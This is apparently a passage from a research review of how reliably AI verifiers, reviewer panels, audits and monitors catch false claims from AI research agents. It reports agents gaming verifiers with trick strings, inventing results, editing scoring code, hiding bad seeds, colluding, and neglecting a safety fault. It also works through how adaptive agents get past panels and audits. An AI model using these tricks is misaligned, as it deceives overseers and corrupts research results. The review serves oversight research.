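Groups of agents can also let problems through without favouring anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

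Teams often chose a less safe option. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. A model that read the transcripts found that Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem or treated it as another agent's responsibility.

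Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on safety than teams. Accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours explained 84% of it. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

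The agents that noticed a dangerous fault and left it alone were mostly keeping to their assigned tasks. They had grounds to object, as a colluding verifier would, but their silence served no shared aim against the person relying on them. The remedies support this reading. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped much more, and worked most reliably together with a written safety specification. It would be surprising if assigning responsibility had helped this much in a group that was protecting a shared goal. In research checks, the practical risk is that each reviewer approves its own part of a project and nobody checks whether the conclusion follows.

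### Evidence of spontaneous collusion

There is very little evidence that AI verifiers collude with research agents when nobody has instructed or trained them to. There are no reports of a verifier recognising a false claim and passing it for the agent's sake in the audits of research agents by Luo, Wen, Chen and their colleagues, or in the experiments on AI reviewers. Most of these studies did not test for such collusion, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

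In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents and the reviewer that approved their proposals were the same model, yet in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. This is weak evidence against collusion, because an agent that expected the reviewer's help would have had no need to mislead it.

The closest example of such collusion is in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), which Mohsin and Rahman cite for collusion among agents that review each other's work. These agents colluded without being told to, but they discussed it openly. A simple classifier that counted words in their messages scored 0.89 at detecting the collusion, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe, trained on agents instructed to collude, did no better than chance.

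## What several different verifiers add

An obvious remedy for one verifier's blind spot is to add other verifiers. Suppose three verifiers each accept 5% of false claims, and a claim passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, a false claim passes with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

If 2% of false claims fall in a blind spot common to all three verifiers, the panel accepts every one of them, even though each verifier still accepts only 5% of false claims overall. The panel's false-positive rate (FPR) is then at least 2%, 160 times the rate for independent errors, and adding more verifiers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 2%.

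Requiring unanimous acceptance also rejects some true claims. If each verifier accepts 90% of true claims and their errors on these are independent, all three will accept 0.9³, or about 73%, of them. If the verifiers tend to reject the same true claims, the figure is closer to 90%. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, independent errors | Share true | False claims accepted, shared blind spot | Share true |
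|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90 | 45 | 67% | 45 | 67% |
| Two of three accept | 97 | 7 | 94% | 20 | 83% |
| All three accept | 73 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 18 | 80% |

If the verifiers' errors are independent, a claim that all of them accept is almost certainly true. Requiring unanimity does slightly worse than a majority vote when the verifiers share the blind spot, because it rejects 24 more true claims and only two more false ones.

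### The effective number of verifiers

Suppose k verifiers each score a claim, each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two verifiers have correlation r. The variance of their average score is

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With independent errors, it would take only

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

verifiers to get the same variance, so this is the panel's effective number. Eight verifiers with r = 0.3 are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

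This figure describes averages of scores over the claims used to measure r, and doesn't determine how many false claims get past a unanimous panel. In the example above, the shared blind spot gives any two verifiers' errors on false claims a correlation of 0.39, so the three are worth about 1.7 independent verifiers. The same correlation could arise if some false claims were harder for every verifier to catch, and then a fourth or fifth verifier would still help. If an agent starts submitting only claims from the blind spot, all three verifiers accept everything it sends, so the panel catches no more of them than one verifier would.

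### What the concentration bound leaves out

The bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in *BadScientist* seems to promise more, because the chance of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as reviewers join the panel. To see what it covers, write reviewer i's score for paper x as

sᵢ(x) = q(x) + b(x) + eᵢ,

where q is the score the paper deserves, b is a bias that the reviewers share on that paper, and eᵢ is independent noise. Averaging more reviews shrinks the noise but leaves b untouched, and the bound counts a decision as right if it agrees with q + b.

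Suppose a fabricated paper deserves a 3, but a bias shared by the whole panel adds 5, so its expected score is 8 and the cutoff is 7. The theorem then counts rejecting the paper as the wrong decision. With scores from 1 to 10 and a variance of 1 per review, it bounds the probability of rejection by exp(−M/8) for M reviewers. For 24 reviewers the bound is 5%, so the panel will accept the fabrication at least 95% of the time.

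Jiang and colleagues assume that reviewers evaluate a paper independently. Even if that assumption held exactly, the problem would remain, because b isn't noise. They also checked the bound on 5,000 simulated papers with one to three reviewers. Error rates stayed well below the bound, and three reviewers cut the noise variance to about a third. The simulation is a fair way to show that a panel's verdict is repeatable, which they needed to show to choose the size of their panel, but it can't show whether real reviewers share a bias.

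### How alike models' errors are

The best broad measurement of how often models make the same mistakes is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The analysis uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and covers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options that would also mislead people, but the cause makes little difference to someone relying on a panel.

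On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect in Kim and colleagues' regression, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often than two average ones. The effect of company was larger in the Hugging Face data, at 7 points for a shared company, compared with 8 for a shared base architecture and 5 for accuracy. In both datasets, picking the best model from each company loses some of the independence gained by mixing companies.

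Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On Helm, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

These models are old, and if the relation with accuracy still holds, today's best models are more alike in their errors. They can still make a better panel of verifiers because they make fewer errors. Suppose two weak models both miss the same 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models both miss the same 10% and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those. The weak pair then shares a wrong answer on 15% of all questions and the strong pair on 7.5%. However, the strong pair's agreement is less reassuring than it would be if its errors were unrelated.

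The overlap matters most when a model judges another model's answer by what it would have said itself, because it then accepts exactly the wrong answers it would have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially when judge and model came from the same company or family.

In a hiring simulation, each firm used a randomly chosen model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but the models left about 20% without one. Some of those applicants may have been weak by any standard, but the 20 firms clearly provided far fewer than 20 independent judgments.

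### Similar reviews and different verdicts

Written reviews show the same tendency. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews of 60 ICLR papers into vectors representing their wording and meaning, then measured how similar they were on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for pairs of AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, averaging 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas no human stock phrase appeared in even 1%.

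In the 75,800 actual reviews from ICLR 2026, the difference across papers was much smaller, at 0.486 for fully AI-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Vectors of this kind also pick up style, so part of the similarity comes from a shared way of writing. Style doesn't explain all of it, though, because the difference grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions.

Scores from two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had a correlation of 0.15. The formula for the effective number of reviewers uses the correlation between their errors. The 0.49 also reflects agreement when both reviewers are right, so it does not show that a panel of any size is worth at most about two independent reviewers. The low correlation with human scores suggests that much of what AI reviewers agree on is not what people value in a paper. Noise in the human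 scores also accounts for part of the low correlation.

Leysen and colleagues found less uniformity among their six AI reviewers, with rank correlations between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. But low agreement is useful only if each reviewer is somewhat accurate, since two reviewers who score at random would have a correlation of about zero. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 50 ICLR papers with the average human score. The correlation was 0.62 for GPT-5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and −0.01 for Llama 4. The average of the three models' scores would probably match the human average less closely than GPT-5's scores alone.

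Reviewers differ even more in strictness than in how they rank papers. Leysen and colleagues' Google reviewers, Flash and Pro, were among those that accepted nearly everything, while Anthropic's Haiku rated only 7% of papers as weak accept or better. If all three had to agree to accept a paper, the panel's decisions would nearly always match Haiku's, and the other two models would only add cost. A majority vote would nearly always follow Flash and Pro. Anyone building a panel therefore has to set a separate cutoff for each model first. Otherwise, the rule for combining votes will affect the result more than anything the reviewers notice.

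### What eight reviewers still miss

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues published the largest test of a mixed panel on 3 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), they used eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to review 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences. The eight reviews combined omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified.

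Human reviewers also miss most of one another's points. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, one human review covered 27% of the weaknesses raised by the paper's other reviewers, and one GPT-5 review covered 52% of the human weaknesses. GPT-5 raised about three times as many points per review, and after adjusting for that, Fichtl and colleagues found that it did about as well as a person. A panel that covers 53% to 67% therefore does better than a single human. Wei and colleagues' main measure also doesn't count sound criticisms that only the models made.

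The comparison with a single model is more troubling, because the seven extra models seem to have added rather little. If eight reviewers each had an independent even chance of mentioning a weakness, all eight would miss it 0.4% of the time, not 33% or more. The two studies used different papers and different ways of matching criticisms, so subtracting 52% from 67% doesn't reliably measure the gain. A CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) comparison of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a similar result. Together, the three models criticised most of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms.

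Wei and colleagues' panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. The correlation r can't be inferred from this figure, even though it is close to the effective number of 2.6 for eight verifiers at r = 0.3, because it also depends on how good each model is compared with a person. A panel of excellent reviewers with nearly identical errors could get the same result as a panel of mediocre reviewers with independent errors.

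When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Discussion raised r in the formula. If r rose from 0.3 to 0.6, eight reviewers would be worth 1.5 independent ones instead of 2.6, even though their consensus would look more convincing. It is better to collect verdicts before the reviewers see each other's.

Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI systems to make final decisions on submissions based on their reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper the conference had rejected.

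Sending only split votes to a person can catch some of a panel's errors, but it misses any that the models make unanimously. *ReviewMap* (2026) compared panels of models with the majority label of five people on a task of classifying 470 comments from peer reviews. When the three leading models in one panel were unanimous, they matched the people's label 94.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% when they were split. Disagreement was therefore a good warning sign. But the models were unanimous on 430 of the 470 comments, so 23 of the panel's 40 mismatches came from unanimous votes and would have been missed by a person checking only the split ones.

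The strongest result in favour of mixing models comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. This gain from pooling is much larger than Wei and colleagues' results would suggest. Planted errors have a definite place in the text, so a reviewer either spots one or doesn't, whereas many human criticisms are judgements on which experts would differ.

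All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, but an agent can easily leave things out, for example by reporting the best of twenty seeds without mentioning the other nineteen. Litvak did not measure false positives, so it is unknown how many pooling would add. The number could be considerable, because 14% to 18% of the individual criticisms from each model in the CMU comparison were factually incorrect, and a panel that rejects a paper whenever any member objects would act on all of them.

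### What an adaptive agent does to a panel

The comparison so far used the same false claims whatever the panel did. An agent that learns from verdicts will move towards claims that pass, and the rule for combining votes determines which claims those are. If all three verifiers must accept, the agent needs a false claim that all three miss. If two are enough, it needs one that at least two miss, and there are usually more of those. If the agent can take a rejected paper to another reviewer until one accepts, it needs a false claim that at least one reviewer misses. Unanimity did slightly worse than a majority vote in the table above, but it works better against an agent that searches for claims that pass.

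The judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments show how a weakness shared by several verifiers can redirect an agent to a different trick. Qwen2.5-7B and the fine-tuned DeepSeek verifier often accepted both "Thought process:" and the lone brace, while Qwen3.6-35B accepted almost nothing but the brace. A panel that required all three to agree would block "Thought process:", the best trick against Qwen2.5-7B, but would still pass the brace on between 17% and 63% of problems, depending on how often the three accept it on the same problems. Adding xVerify, which hardly ever accepted any of the patterns, would block the brace almost completely. This is only arithmetic on the measured rates, since Lyu and colleagues didn't train a model against a panel, but it suggests that adding one verifier without the common weakness helps more than adding several that have it.

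Even when no single trick works on every verifier, an agent may be able to combine several in one submission, each aimed at a different verifier. How long it takes to find them depends heavily on whether the agent sees individual votes or only the joint verdict. Suppose one candidate trick in ten works on each of three verifiers, and tricks for different verifiers don't interfere. If the agent sees each vote, it can work on the verifiers separately and needs an average of at most about 30 submissions. If it sees only the joint verdict, it must get all three tricks right at once, which takes about 1,000 on average. In *BadScientist*, fabricated papers that used all five strategies did worse than those that only claimed large gains, so real tricks interfere to some extent. Keeping individual votes private takes no extra effort and should still slow the search a good deal.

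An agent can tune a paper against one model it has access to, without testing it on the panel itself. The gains may carry over to other models, as they often did for Li, Zhang and colleagues' rewritten abstracts. Baumann and colleagues' rewriting also raised the average similarity between two papers by 6.5%, and AI reviews of a rewritten paper resembled one another slightly more than reviews of the original did. This is what one would expect if the models favour the same qualities in a paper.

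In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used the same model to review and revise each paper, and they attacked each of the three reviewers separately. Their method worked against all three. That alone doesn't show that it would defeat a panel, because the same revised paper would have to fool every reviewer.

### Keeping the choice of verifier secret

An organiser can also keep a pool of verifiers and secretly draw one at random for each claim. If a false claim fools j of the m verifiers in the pool, it passes with probability j/m. An agent that has tuned its paper to fool one known verifier then depends on the same tricks working on the others, and such tricks seem to transfer only partially between models.

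For a single submission, choosing verifiers at random gives weaker protection than running the whole pool and requiring every verifier to accept. A false claim that fools five verifiers out of ten passes one randomly chosen verifier half the time. If three different verifiers are chosen and all must accept, it passes 8% of the time, and it never passes all ten. But random choice costs less and rejects fewer true claims. If errors were independent, ten verifiers that each accept 90% of true claims would unanimously accept only 35% of them.

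Drawing a new verifier at random for each resubmission would undo much of the benefit. A claim that fools two verifiers in ten has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The organiser can prevent this by using the same hidden verifier for every version of a claim, but the agent then gets repeated feedback from that verifier and can start to learn what it accepts. A limit on resubmissions would deal with both problems, though it would also restrict honest authors.

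Hiding which verifier will be used also doesn't protect against a blind spot that the whole pool shares. An agent that knows only the general habits of language models can target that blind spot without knowing which verifier will check its claim, and an agent that knows the pool can look for the claim that the most verifiers would wrongly accept. If one verifier is clearly better than the others on the claims an agent might try, always using that verifier is better than drawing one at random.

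### Different companies or different kinds of check

Two language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and both judge a paper by reading it. A program that re-runs the paper's code uses the output as evidence, so it is less likely to fail on the same claims as a language model. That can matter more than how accurate each check is by itself.

The unanimous panel with the shared blind spot accepted 73 true claims and 18 false ones. If a fourth model with the same blind spot and a 90% true-positive rate is added, the panel accepts 66 true claims and still 18 false ones, so the share that is true falls from 80% to 78%. Now suppose the fourth check is instead a replication attempt that confirms 90% of true claims and wrongly confirms 30% of false ones, both inside and outside the blind spot. On its own, replication looks much worse than a model with a 5% false-positive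 rate, but it cuts the accepted false claims from 18 to about 5, and 92% of the claims the panel accepts are then true.

Gaia2's verifier is the closest real example, because adding exact checks to a language model's judgement removed nearly all of its false acceptances. A second model probably would not have done that. Luo and colleagues' auditor also improved greatly when the same model was given the code and logs, so new evidence can help even without a new verifier.

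The kind of check to add depends on the flaw. The entries below are judgements about typical cases where one AI reviewer has already accepted the paper.

| Flaw | Second AI reviewer | Re-running the code | Repeating the work with new data and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Seldom catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Only the luckiest seed reported | Seldom catches it | Misses it if the seed is fixed | Usually catches it |
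| Test data leaked into training | Sometimes catches it, given the code | Misses it | Catches it if the new data don't contain the leak |
| Conclusion broader than the experiment | Sometimes catches it | Misses it | Catches it only if the new data go beyond the original setting |

Re-running code often takes few resources. *PaperAnchor* (2026) does this for agent-written papers, recomputing the numbers instead of relying on the text. An agent can't make an invented average match the data by rewriting the abstract. But if the agent leaked test data into training, the recomputed number will still match. Formal proof has a similar limit, because the statement it proves may not be the one in the paper.

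Monitors that read a model's internal activity differ from all of these because they examine the agent (or a verifier) rather than the claim, so a persuasive paper shouldn't influence them. They might catch an agent that knows its result is invented, which is hard to see from the paper alone, but they can't catch an honest mistake. On present evidence, they are weak at the harder task of detecting a hidden decision, as Mohsin and Rahman's committee test showed. A probe that catches just under half of such attempts could still be useful as one check among several, provided nobody trains the agent against it.

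People most often propose human reading as the check, and the evidence for it is mixed. Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI review scores predicted the conference's decisions on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. The comparison favored humans, because most reviews were human and the committee had read them. King and Worthington cite two comparisons on journal manuscripts that disagree. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, but editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. The *BMJ Open* result is more relevant to a panel that already contains AI reviewers, because a person who writes a worse review overall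 may still be the better addition if they notice different things.

That benefit disappears if the person hands the job to a model. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how much reviews of the same paper overlap in the problems they raise. At ICLR, the overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027. Across both years, the overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher for pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written than for unflagged pairs.

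AI-written reviews probably explain part of the rise, but they don't seem to explain all of it. Even if every pair had changed from unflagged to flagged in a year, a difference of 4.5 points would account for only about half of the increase. The detector may miss many AI-assisted reviews, which would make the measured difference too small. Either way, an organiser who counts three human reviewers as three separate checks is now probably overcounting.

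### Varied training and varied checking

If a varied panel is harder to fool, training agents against varied verifiers also seems natural, because a trick that works on only one of them would seldom earn a reward. However, some exploits work on all of them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because an agent can work out what any grader rewards and supply it.

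Training with many verifiers limits how often a trick specific to one verifier is reinforced, but it doesn't limit the general habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes. With a single verifier, both a trick that fools it and the general habit can be reinforced in all 10,000. With 100 different verifiers, each specific trick can be reinforced in only 100 episodes, while the general habit can still be reinforced in all 10,000. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking could similarly start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough. The relation between the starting rate and the variety needed was roughly a power law.

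Using several verifiers also favours honest competence, because doing the task properly works under every reasonable verifier. OpenAI reports that training models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations produced good behaviour well outside the training situations, and that this behaviour persisted under adversarial pressure. Varied training seems to generalise whichever broad trait the rewards favour. The danger is probably greatest on hard problems, as it is with single tricks.

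Direct evidence on reward-seeking is still limited. Højmark and colleagues saw it rise during one training run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model family, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Neither study varied the diversity of training while holding compute fixed, so neither tests the prediction.

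If the prediction is right, using the same variety of verifiers in training and at the final check would be a mistake. A hidden panel is useful because the agent hasn't learned to handle the verifiers on it, but an agent trained against a hundred verifiers has had a lot of practice at working out what an unfamiliar one will accept. It would be safer to keep some verifiers out of training, and to choose ones of a different kind, so that what the agent has learned about getting claims past language models is of little use. Replication on new data is the most attractive candidate, because a false claim will usually fail to replicate even if the agent knows exactly how its experiment will be repeated.

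## What adversarial auditing adds

An adversarial audit is a deeper check by a party whose task is to find false or unsound claims that the ordinary verifier accepts. The auditor may be a person, a model or both, and usually has more evidence than the verifier had, such as the code, the run logs or a repeat of the experiment. Unlike a panel of verifiers, which gives every claim several ordinary checks, an auditor looks for flaws in claims that have already passed. This usually takes too much work to do for all of them.

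People use audits to screen out false claims before anyone relies on them, to estimate how many false claims the verifier lets through, and to deter agents from exploiting it. An audit can serve one purpose well and another badly. For example, checking one claim in a hundred screens out almost no false claims, but it can give a decent estimate of how many the verifier lets through.

### How many audits it takes to deter exploitation

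Game theorists study deterrence with a model called the inspection game. Suppose an agent gains g when it exploits the verifier successfully, loses L when an audit exposes it, and gets nothing extra for honest work. The auditor checks a random share q of accepted claims, and an audit of an exploit exposes it with probability d. Exploitation then earns, on average,

(1 − qd)g − qdL,

so it stops paying when

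qd > g / (g + L).

If L is four times g, the right-hand side is 20%. If audits expose 65% of exploits, auditors have to check 0.2/0.65, or about 31%, of accepted claims. If audits expose fewer than 20%, even auditing every claim is not enough.

False alarms make honest work less attractive, so auditors must check a larger share of claims. If one in ten audits of honest claims wrongly imposes the same loss, the required share rises from 31% to 35%.

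The effect of auditing also depends on whether the organiser can commit to an audit rate in advance. Without that commitment, if agents stop exploiting the verifier, audits find nothing and look like a waste of money, so the organiser cuts them back and agents can gain from exploitation again. In equilibrium, agents exploit the verifier some of the time and the organiser audits some of the time. If an audit costs c, detects an exploit with probability d, and saves h when it does, the organiser is indifferent about auditing when the share of claims that are exploits is c/(dh). With h at 20 times c and d at 65%, that share is 7.7%. It doesn't depend on the penalty L, so a harsher penalty lets the organiser audit less often but doesn't reduce exploitation. To do better, the organiser has to set the audit rate in advance and maintain it through long periods when audits find nothing.

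### What a model can lose

L has no obvious meaning when the agent is a model, but during training it can be a negative reward. This works even if the model doesn't understand the penalty, because training makes an exploit less common if its average result is bad. However, the training method can shrink the penalty. GRPO, which Lyu and colleagues used, rescales the rewards within each group of responses. If an exploit is the only one of eight responses with a nonzero reward, a reward of 1 gives it an advantage of 2.47 and a penalty of 4 gives it −2.47, the same as a penalty of 1 would. In such groups, for training to discourage the exploit, qd has to exceed 50% instead of 20%, and auditors have to check 77% of claims instead of 31%.

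Disqualifying a result is a weaker penalty. The agent loses what it gained by cheating but is no worse off than if it had submitted nothing, so L is zero. It does give up the chance of succeeding honestly. If honest work would succeed with probability s and earn the same g, exploitation has a lower expected gain than honest work when qd exceeds 1 − s. That threshold is 50% for a problem the agent solves half the time and 83% for one it solves one time in six. Audits that expose 65% of exploits can't reach the higher threshold. Disqualification therefore deters cheating least on hard problems, where cheating has the largest advantage over honest work.

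If a model with fixed weights and no lasting memory submits a paper, an audit that refutes the paper months later has no effect on the model. The prospect of an audit can deter such a model only if it has information about the audits and earlier training has made it respond to that information. The people who run the agent have things to lose, including their reputation, so audits may deter them from deploying an agent that cheats even when audits can't deter the agent itself.

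### Estimating what got through

The simplest way to estimate how many accepted claims are flawed is to audit a random sample of them. If auditors check 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted claims have a flaw they would have found. They can't estimate how many flaws they would have missed without knowing their own detection rate.

Planted errors are one way to measure it. Someone inserts K known errors among the real claims, and the auditors, who don't know which errors are planted, find k of them along with m real ones. The estimated number of real errors is then

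m · K / k.

If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones, there are about 50 real errors in total, and about ten remain undetected. Chance variation in the 80% catch rate alone gives a range of about 46 to 56 for the total.

The estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the auditors catch just 40% of the real errors, there are 100 of them and 60 remain. An agent that adapts makes the estimate too low, because it drops the errors that auditors catch and keeps the ones they miss. If there are still 50 real errors but the auditors now find only a fifth of them, they report ten and the formula gives 12.5. The organiser sees a large improvement even though the number of real errors hasn't changed.

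Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in research papers, and their results show how much detection depends on the kind of error. The errors were misquoted sources, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general faults, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each kind came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The researchers spread each paper's errors over three copies so that no copy had more than four. The table shows detection rates on the astrophysics papers for six of the twelve reviewing systems.

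| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 8.9% | 42.2% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
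| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have fetched them but never did. It wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts to check numbers and equations when given detailed instructions, but none when given the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools both times.

An adapting agent can use these differences to hide errors. Suppose a set of astrophysics papers contains 100 misquoted sources and no other errors. GPT-5.5 would find about 18 of them, and dividing by its overall detection rate of 61.3% would give an estimate of 30. Using a separate rate for each kind of error would correct the estimate, but only for the kinds someone thought to plant. Detection rates also vary by field. GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine-learning papers, probably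 in part because the models know that literature better.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems flagged in unaltered papers were clearly false alarms. But the leading systems' objections to the mathematics were wrong 30% of the time on astrophysics papers and 67% of the time on machine-learning papers. Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which of these objections were wrong, so the comparison may favour Skepthical somewhat.

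*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) found much lower detection rates. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and left the evidence against each one elsewhere in the manuscript. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when the prompt asked for an ordinary review. Adding a sentence that told them to cross-check the claims increased this to 22.2%. In their ordinary reviews, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Supplying the figures made detection worse, but when the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received.

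Both models are much weaker than the best ones in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, so the two results don't conflict. They show that a detection rate is specific to the auditor, prompt and set of errors. At a rate of 12.1%, each real error found implies about eight in total, and a small mistake in the rate greatly changes the estimated total.

Most of the errors in both studies contradict something else in the paper or in a source it cites. An agent that reports only its best seed, or trains on leaked test data, may leave no such contradiction. Auditors who read only the paper will probably do worse on such flaws than these rates suggest.

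### Finding one bad command in a million characters

Auditors can find more of these flaws if they have a record of how the agent worked. HackBench (Li et al., October 2026) tests whether models can find reward hacking in such records. It contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks through a command line. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

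The hacks fall into eight types, including inventing result files, editing scoring code, training on test data and leaving out bad results. One agent working to speed up a language model returned dummy text whenever the benchmark was running, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens a second.

Only 41 of the transcripts contain hacks that agents committed on their own. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few types of hack. For the other 128, the model GLM-5.2 inserted hacking commands into real research records and changed the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the models' disagreements.

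Each monitor read a whole transcript and flagged commands as part of a hack. Precision is the share of flagged commands that were part of a hack, and recall is the share of hacking commands that the monitor flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three figures are averages over the transcripts.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
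| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

These scores understate how useful the monitor is for screening. A monitor that finds two of the ten commands in a hack has a recall of 20%, but a person who follows up on either one will probably uncover the rest. On this set, Opus 5 would often lead an investigator to the hack.

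HackBench doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest transcript, because every transcript in it contains a hack. That rate largely determines whether screening is practical. Suppose 2.4% of transcripts contain cheating, the share that the monitor in Anthropic's August 2026 study flagged. If a monitor catches 73% of the cheating and also flags 5% of honest transcripts, only 26% of the transcripts it flags will contain cheating. HackBench may also leave out the hardest cases, because GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates for natural hacks and any it overlooked are missing.

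Some cases also depend on what people count as cheating. Li and colleagues describe agents in a contest to train a small language model quickly. The agents froze the model's weights or stopped training as soon as it reached the target. METR, which was studying the agents, needed the contest's maintainer to say which gains were legitimate.

Adversarial auditing requires a record of the run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without these, an outside auditor has little more evidence than an ordinary reviewer.

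### Attacking the verifier first

An auditor can also look for flaws in the verifier before an agent finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A later paper by many of the same researchers reports the same number of successful attacks but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%, so the share depends on the counting method.

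Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs with a loop of three roles:

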